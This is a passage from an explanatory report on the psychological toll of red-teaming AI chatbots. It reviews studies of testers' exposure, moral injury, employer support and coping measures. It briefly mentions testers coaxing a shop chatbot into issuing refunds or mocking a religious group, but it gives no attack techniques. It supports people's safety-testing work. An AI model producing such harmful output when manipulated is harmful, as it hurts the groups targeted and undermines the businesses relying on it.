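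The shop can avoid much of this uncertainty by fixing the problem outside the model. If the payment system rejects every refund that an employee hasn't approved, an engineer can test that rule directly, regardless of what a user gets the chatbot to write.

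## Protecting the people who do the testing

To test a repair, someone has to go back to the material that caused the problem. This is merely dull for the shop's planted reviews, but a tester who got the chatbot to mock a religious group has to think of new ways to ask for the jokes, read the replies and decide how offensive they are. Testers of other products may have to do this with material about suicide or racist violence, possibly for months.

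### Inventing harm as well as reading it

Red teamers spend their days with disturbing material, as content moderators do, but they also help create it. According to Gillespie and colleagues, a red teamer may have to take on the character of a trafficker or a racist, invent a plan that this person might use against the system, and judge what the system produces. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) quotes a red teamer who prepared by reading white supremacist blogs to learn how people there talk, then shared what they had learned with the team.

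A red teamer succeeds when the model produces something bad, and worse outputs are usually more valuable findings. Gillespie and colleagues quote one tester's proposed motto: "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." Someone who is good at this may start to wonder what it says about them. The researchers connect this to moral injury, the distress people feel when they do, or fail to prevent, something that violates their moral code. They also compare red teamers to undercover police officers, who can lose their sense of who they are by regularly breaking rules for a good cause.

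Bullying a chatbot may be stressful for testers even though nobody else gets hurt. As evidence, *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) cites a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated learner. They knew the learner wasn't real but still showed physical signs of stress. The signs were weaker, though still measurable, when the learner communicated only by text, which is closer to testing a chatbot. This is good evidence that pretending to do harm can be stressful at the time, but not that the stress lasts. The paper also cites studies of soldiers who killed in war and of slaughterhouse workers, but those comparisons are weaker because the deaths were real.

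Not everyone finds red teaming distressing. Most of the hobbyists Inie and colleagues interviewed attacked models out of curiosity or for fun, and Pendse and colleagues note that red teamers in an Anthropic study felt positive about their tasks. But employees may not be able to refuse an assignment, whereas hobbyists choose their subjects and can stop at any time.

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) describes psychological research on red teamers as limited, and with little direct evidence, most arguments for protecting them rely on research on content moderators. *I've Seen Enough* (2025), one of the more careful studies of moderators, compared American moderators with people in technical support and data labelling, using both clinical interviews and questionnaires. It concludes that moderation may put some workers at higher risk of mental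 health problems, but doesn't claim that the work causes them. It recommends similar protections for red teamers and moderators because they see similar material.

### Nine red teamers among 67 content workers

*AURA* offers the fullest evidence of any study that includes red teamers. Between June and August 2023, the researchers, most of them at Microsoft Research, surveyed and interviewed people whose jobs involved moderating online material, labelling data or red teaming AI systems. They then held two workshops to discuss the results and their recommendations.

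| Stage | People | Red teamers |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | 67 | 9, of whom 4 did no moderation or labelling |
| Interviews | 22 | 7, of whom 1 did no moderation or labelling |
| Workshops | 14 | 1 volunteer AI tester |

Zhang and colleagues count 96 participants rather than 103, presumably because some took part in more than one stage. They recruited through technology companies and their contractors, and all but one of the survey respondents worked full time. The results therefore provide little evidence about volunteers or people who do small online tasks for pay. They also leave out people who found the work unbearable and quit.

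Of the 67 respondents, 41 spent 30 to 40 hours a week reviewing or generating content. The nine red teamers in the group had a much lower median of 15 hours, and even that may include other work, since five of them also moderated or labelled content. They typically spent 1.5 hours a day on content without a break, compared with 3.5 hours for the whole group. Eight of the nine dealt with hate speech, eight with self-harm and eight with misinformation.

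Interviewees complained about how the work was organised as well as its content. Several wanted clearer warnings about what they would see. Many felt pressure to work long hours because their employers measured productivity by time or by the amount of content reviewed. Others saw no way to be promoted. One had become hardened to harmful material and thought this could cloud their judgement, which would be a problem for anyone rating how bad a chatbot's reply is. A red teamer said their team limited its weekly testing sessions but was always overbooked.

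The same person described a dilemma in assigning the work. A team needs people from different backgrounds, but someone who repeatedly reads insults about their own group may suffer in the long run. At the shop, a tester who belongs to the religious group in the jokes might be the best at judging them but also the most hurt by them.

Zhang and colleagues report that the better someone red-teamed a model, the worse they "could feel about themselves". They don't say how many interviewees described this, and only seven interviewees did any red teaming. Pendse and colleagues repeat this finding about guilt without the "could". They also say red teamers report nightmares and symptoms of post-traumatic stress, citing *AURA* and press accounts. But *AURA* gives figures for sleep and nightmares only for all 67 respondents together, and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare in that group.

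Moral injury was also one of the three problems workshop participants were least likely to recognise. Most of the participants were moderators or did similar work, and may never have had to get a model to produce harmful content, so their doubts are weak evidence against the red teamers' accounts.

### Useful aids and uncertain correlations

Respondents rated the usefulness of 17 work tools and 23 ways of coping. The highest-rated tools were speed controls for video and audio (4.1 out of 5), followed by automatic verification and automatic warnings (both 3.9). The highest-rated ways of coping were disconnecting from work (4.1), followed by journaling, distracting activities and professional support such as therapy (all 3.9), and being outside (3.8). These averages include all respondents, but speed controls don't help anyone testing a text-only chatbot.

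Two red teamers used prepared lists of prompts, an aid better suited to their work, and one found it reassuring to think "I didn't come up with this". Such lists may ease the guilt of inventing something vile, but they give testers less chance to find new kinds of failure.

Zhang and colleagues also found that people tended to sleep worse if they spent more hours a week with the content (a correlation of 0.357) or spent longer on it without a break (0.430). On a simple reading, weekly hours account for about 13% of the differences in sleep quality, and time without a break for about 18%. With 67 people, the first correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.55.

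Even if the link is real, the content may not be its cause. Someone who works 40 hours a week may sleep worse than someone who works 15, whatever material they see. People with the longest exposure may also be contractors who worry about money or work night shifts. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to include a comparison group that worked the same hours with harmless material, or follow people as their assignments changed. *AURA* did neither, and it reports only the statistically significant correlations without giving the total number calculated. If the researchers had tested 40 unrelated pairs, about two would have appeared significant by chance.

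The correlations are even less informative about red teamers, because Zhang and colleagues didn't calculate them separately for that group. That was probably sensible. With nine people, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.67 to pass the same test, so a moderate effect could easily be missed.

The study ends with eight recommendations, including using job advertisements to describe the disturbing content, letting workers adjust their tools, and showing workers what their work has achieved. Workshop participants mostly worried about how employers would carry out the recommendations. One said that attending a career event would use up hours meant for reviewing content. No organisation had tried the recommendations together when the study came out, so there is no evidence yet that they would reduce distress.

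### What employers provide

All 67 respondents in *AURA* had access to professional support. Ren and colleagues report, without giving a count, that most companies in the Chinese interviews offered no formal psychological help. Participant 8, who worked for an outsourcing firm, said managers might offer some guidance in meetings, but "we have to take responsibility for maintaining our own mental health".

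The two findings don't necessarily conflict. Most participants in *AURA* had full-time jobs, and companies that agree to distribute a survey about well-being may be the ones that already provide for it. Even in that study, a red teamer said that well-being sessions were "not for vendors", meaning people who work for an outside firm. Crowdworkers are probably worse off. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) notes that they are less likely than full-time moderators to have a human-resources department or any recourse after emotional harm.

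People don't always use the support they have. Five of the nine red teamers in *AURA* had used professional support, compared with 43 of the other 58 respondents (74%). One person didn't feel affected enough to need it. Another, who red-teamed only occasionally, was content with a walk or a game of Tetris after seeing a disturbing image. They thought someone who did the work all day should perhaps have to take such breaks.

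Low use of therapists can also mean that people are afraid or too busy to ask for help. Gillespie and colleagues mention organisers of a public red-teaming event who took it as a sign of safety that nobody had used the on-call therapists. The researchers object that stigma, insecure jobs and performance targets keep people from seeing therapists, while non-disclosure agreements have kept workers from complaining about their conditions.

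Where employers provided no formal support, the Chinese red teamers relied on one another or put up with the strain. Talking to colleagues may help. Pendse and colleagues cite research by Spence and colleagues, which found that moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed, but those who used mental health services were not. This doesn't show that the services fail, because the most distressed people are also the most likely to seek them. But talking can also burden colleagues, who have to cope with the same material. One red teamer told Ren and colleagues, "I feel like I'm also contributing to the mental harm [of my colleagues]."

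### Who gets the pornography

Participant 3, who worked for an online shop, said managers gradually moved the job of testing for AI-generated pornography from men to women, until women did all of it. When she joined, the red team had more men than women. A male colleague who had left before she arrived told her that looking at the material had affected his sex life, and a manager said the work could harm men's physical health. She said any new female red teamer would also be assigned to this testing.

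Ren and colleagues add that managers thought women were more "stable" and less likely to quit. If so, the company noticed that the work was hurting people and responded by giving it to a different group. A manager who believed the material harmed men had no obvious reason to assume it was safe for women.

Participant 3 also said that a meeting felt slightly uncomfortable when a man presented pornographic output to the team, and much more normal when a woman did. Such reactions could keep the arrangement going without anyone ordering it.

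This account rests mainly on one person, and part of it is second-hand. The researchers quote no manager or male colleague from her company. Their only other evidence is a remark by participant 16, a male university researcher, who said generative AI comes from Western countries where people see women as more comfortable with sexual content. The paper presents this remark in one place as an example of men's concerns being dismissed, and in another as an example of a man dismissing such concerns. On either reading, the remark doesn't confirm what happened at her company.

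### Measures borrowed from other jobs

Pendse and colleagues divide red teaming into four activities and, for each, look for a profession that has learned to cope with it. The table gives their main proposals.

| Activity | Profession | Proposals for red teamers |
|---|---|---|
| Playing a malicious person | Actors | Practise "de-roling", or deliberately stepping out of character after a session; treat the attacker as a separate person; use a different account or chat program for attacks; discuss with others how it felt |
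| Thinking about possible victims | Therapists | See each task as part of a larger effort to protect people; rotate between projects |
| Recording what the model produced | Conflict photographers | Learn one's own warning signs, such as drinking more or sleeping badly; use a small ritual before and after viewing; have staff who know the work and can spot distress |
| Reviewing harmful material repeatedly | Content moderators | Shrink images and mute sound; pay experienced colleagues to offer support; keep counselling confidential and separate from the employer; tell testers which safeguards their findings led to |

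They cite no trial of any of these measures on red teamers. The nearest thing to direct evidence is what individual red teamers told Zhang and colleagues. One found group therapy helpful because others had had similar experiences, and another processed difficult material with their team. These accounts support talking to colleagues, but they don't measure whether it made anyone feel better. Anthropic gave its red teamers questionnaires about their well-being, which can detect a problem but don't test whether any of the measures help.

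The other proposals rest on analogies with other jobs, some closer than others. Moderators see much the same material as red teamers, so muting a disturbing video should help both. Actors, like red teamers, speak as people they may despise. The practitioners who tried PersonaTeaming held back more when they wrote in the first person, which suggests that some distance from the character could make the work easier, though the trial didn't measure distress.

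It is probably better for testers to step out of character only after the session ends. A red teamer at a public event said that people get more interesting results when they draw on their own experience, so a tester who stays detached from the attacker's role throughout may be calmer but find less.

Two of the proposals are somewhat at odds. One encourages testers to see their work as playful and creative, while the other encourages them to see it as "bearing witness" to harm on behalf of people whom AI might hurt. Either could help a tester, but it may be difficult to think of a conversation about suicide as playful. Changing how people think about their work is also cheaper than giving them shorter hours or health insurance, so employers might do only that. Pendse and colleagues recognise this risk and argue that, besides individual coping strategies, testers need structural changes such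 as secure jobs and perhaps an organisation like the American actors' union to bargain for recovery time.

Gillespie and colleagues list some simple protections: content warnings, breaks, the right to opt out and a choice of topics. They are more cautious about monitoring testers' moods, because it can turn into surveillance and an employer may not want a record showing that the work is harmful.

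### Does automation reduce exposure?

Software could spare people some of this work by writing the attacks and screening the results. But participant 5 pointed out that the tools meant to label harmful content automatically are trained on content that people have labelled. He called the question of whether those tools protect red teamers a chicken-and-egg problem, and said the labelling was repetitive and mentally exhausting.

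If people label 1,000 disturbing replies, a detector trained on those labels might screen 100,000 others so that people don't have to read them. But attackers find new tricks and developers release new models, so somebody has to keep labelling. If a company outsources that work, the detector might protect its employees while contractors see the worst of the material.

Screening can also make the remaining work more intense. In the earlier example of a model judge, 20 of 1,000 replies were harmful, and the judge flagged 67, of which 18 were harmful. Someone who reads only the flagged replies saves a great deal of time but still sees 18 of the 20 harmful ones. More than one in four of the replies they read is harmful, compared with one in 50 for someone who reads all 1,000.

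Automation may also leave red teamers with more disturbing material. *Locating Risk* (2025) observes that as software takes over routine labelling, people are left with more complex and sensitive tasks, including adversarial testing. Pendse and colleagues expect the same in red teaming, where people may have to produce the extreme content that automated attackers can't yet find. Gillespie and colleagues worry that managers who believe the work is automated will stop paying for the well-being of those who still do it. These predictions are reasonable, but none of the three works measured what happened to red teamers after their employer introduced automation.

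In *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation*, workshop organisers Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues (2026) describe a tension between testing on a larger scale and protecting the people involved. In the same example, if software runs ten times as many attacks, the judge will flag about 670 replies, of which 180 are harmful. A team that reads them all increases its exposure tenfold. If it reads a random tenth, it will see about 18 harmful replies, as before, but its estimate of the failure rate will be less precise than if it read them all, and it will be more likely to miss a rare kind of failure.
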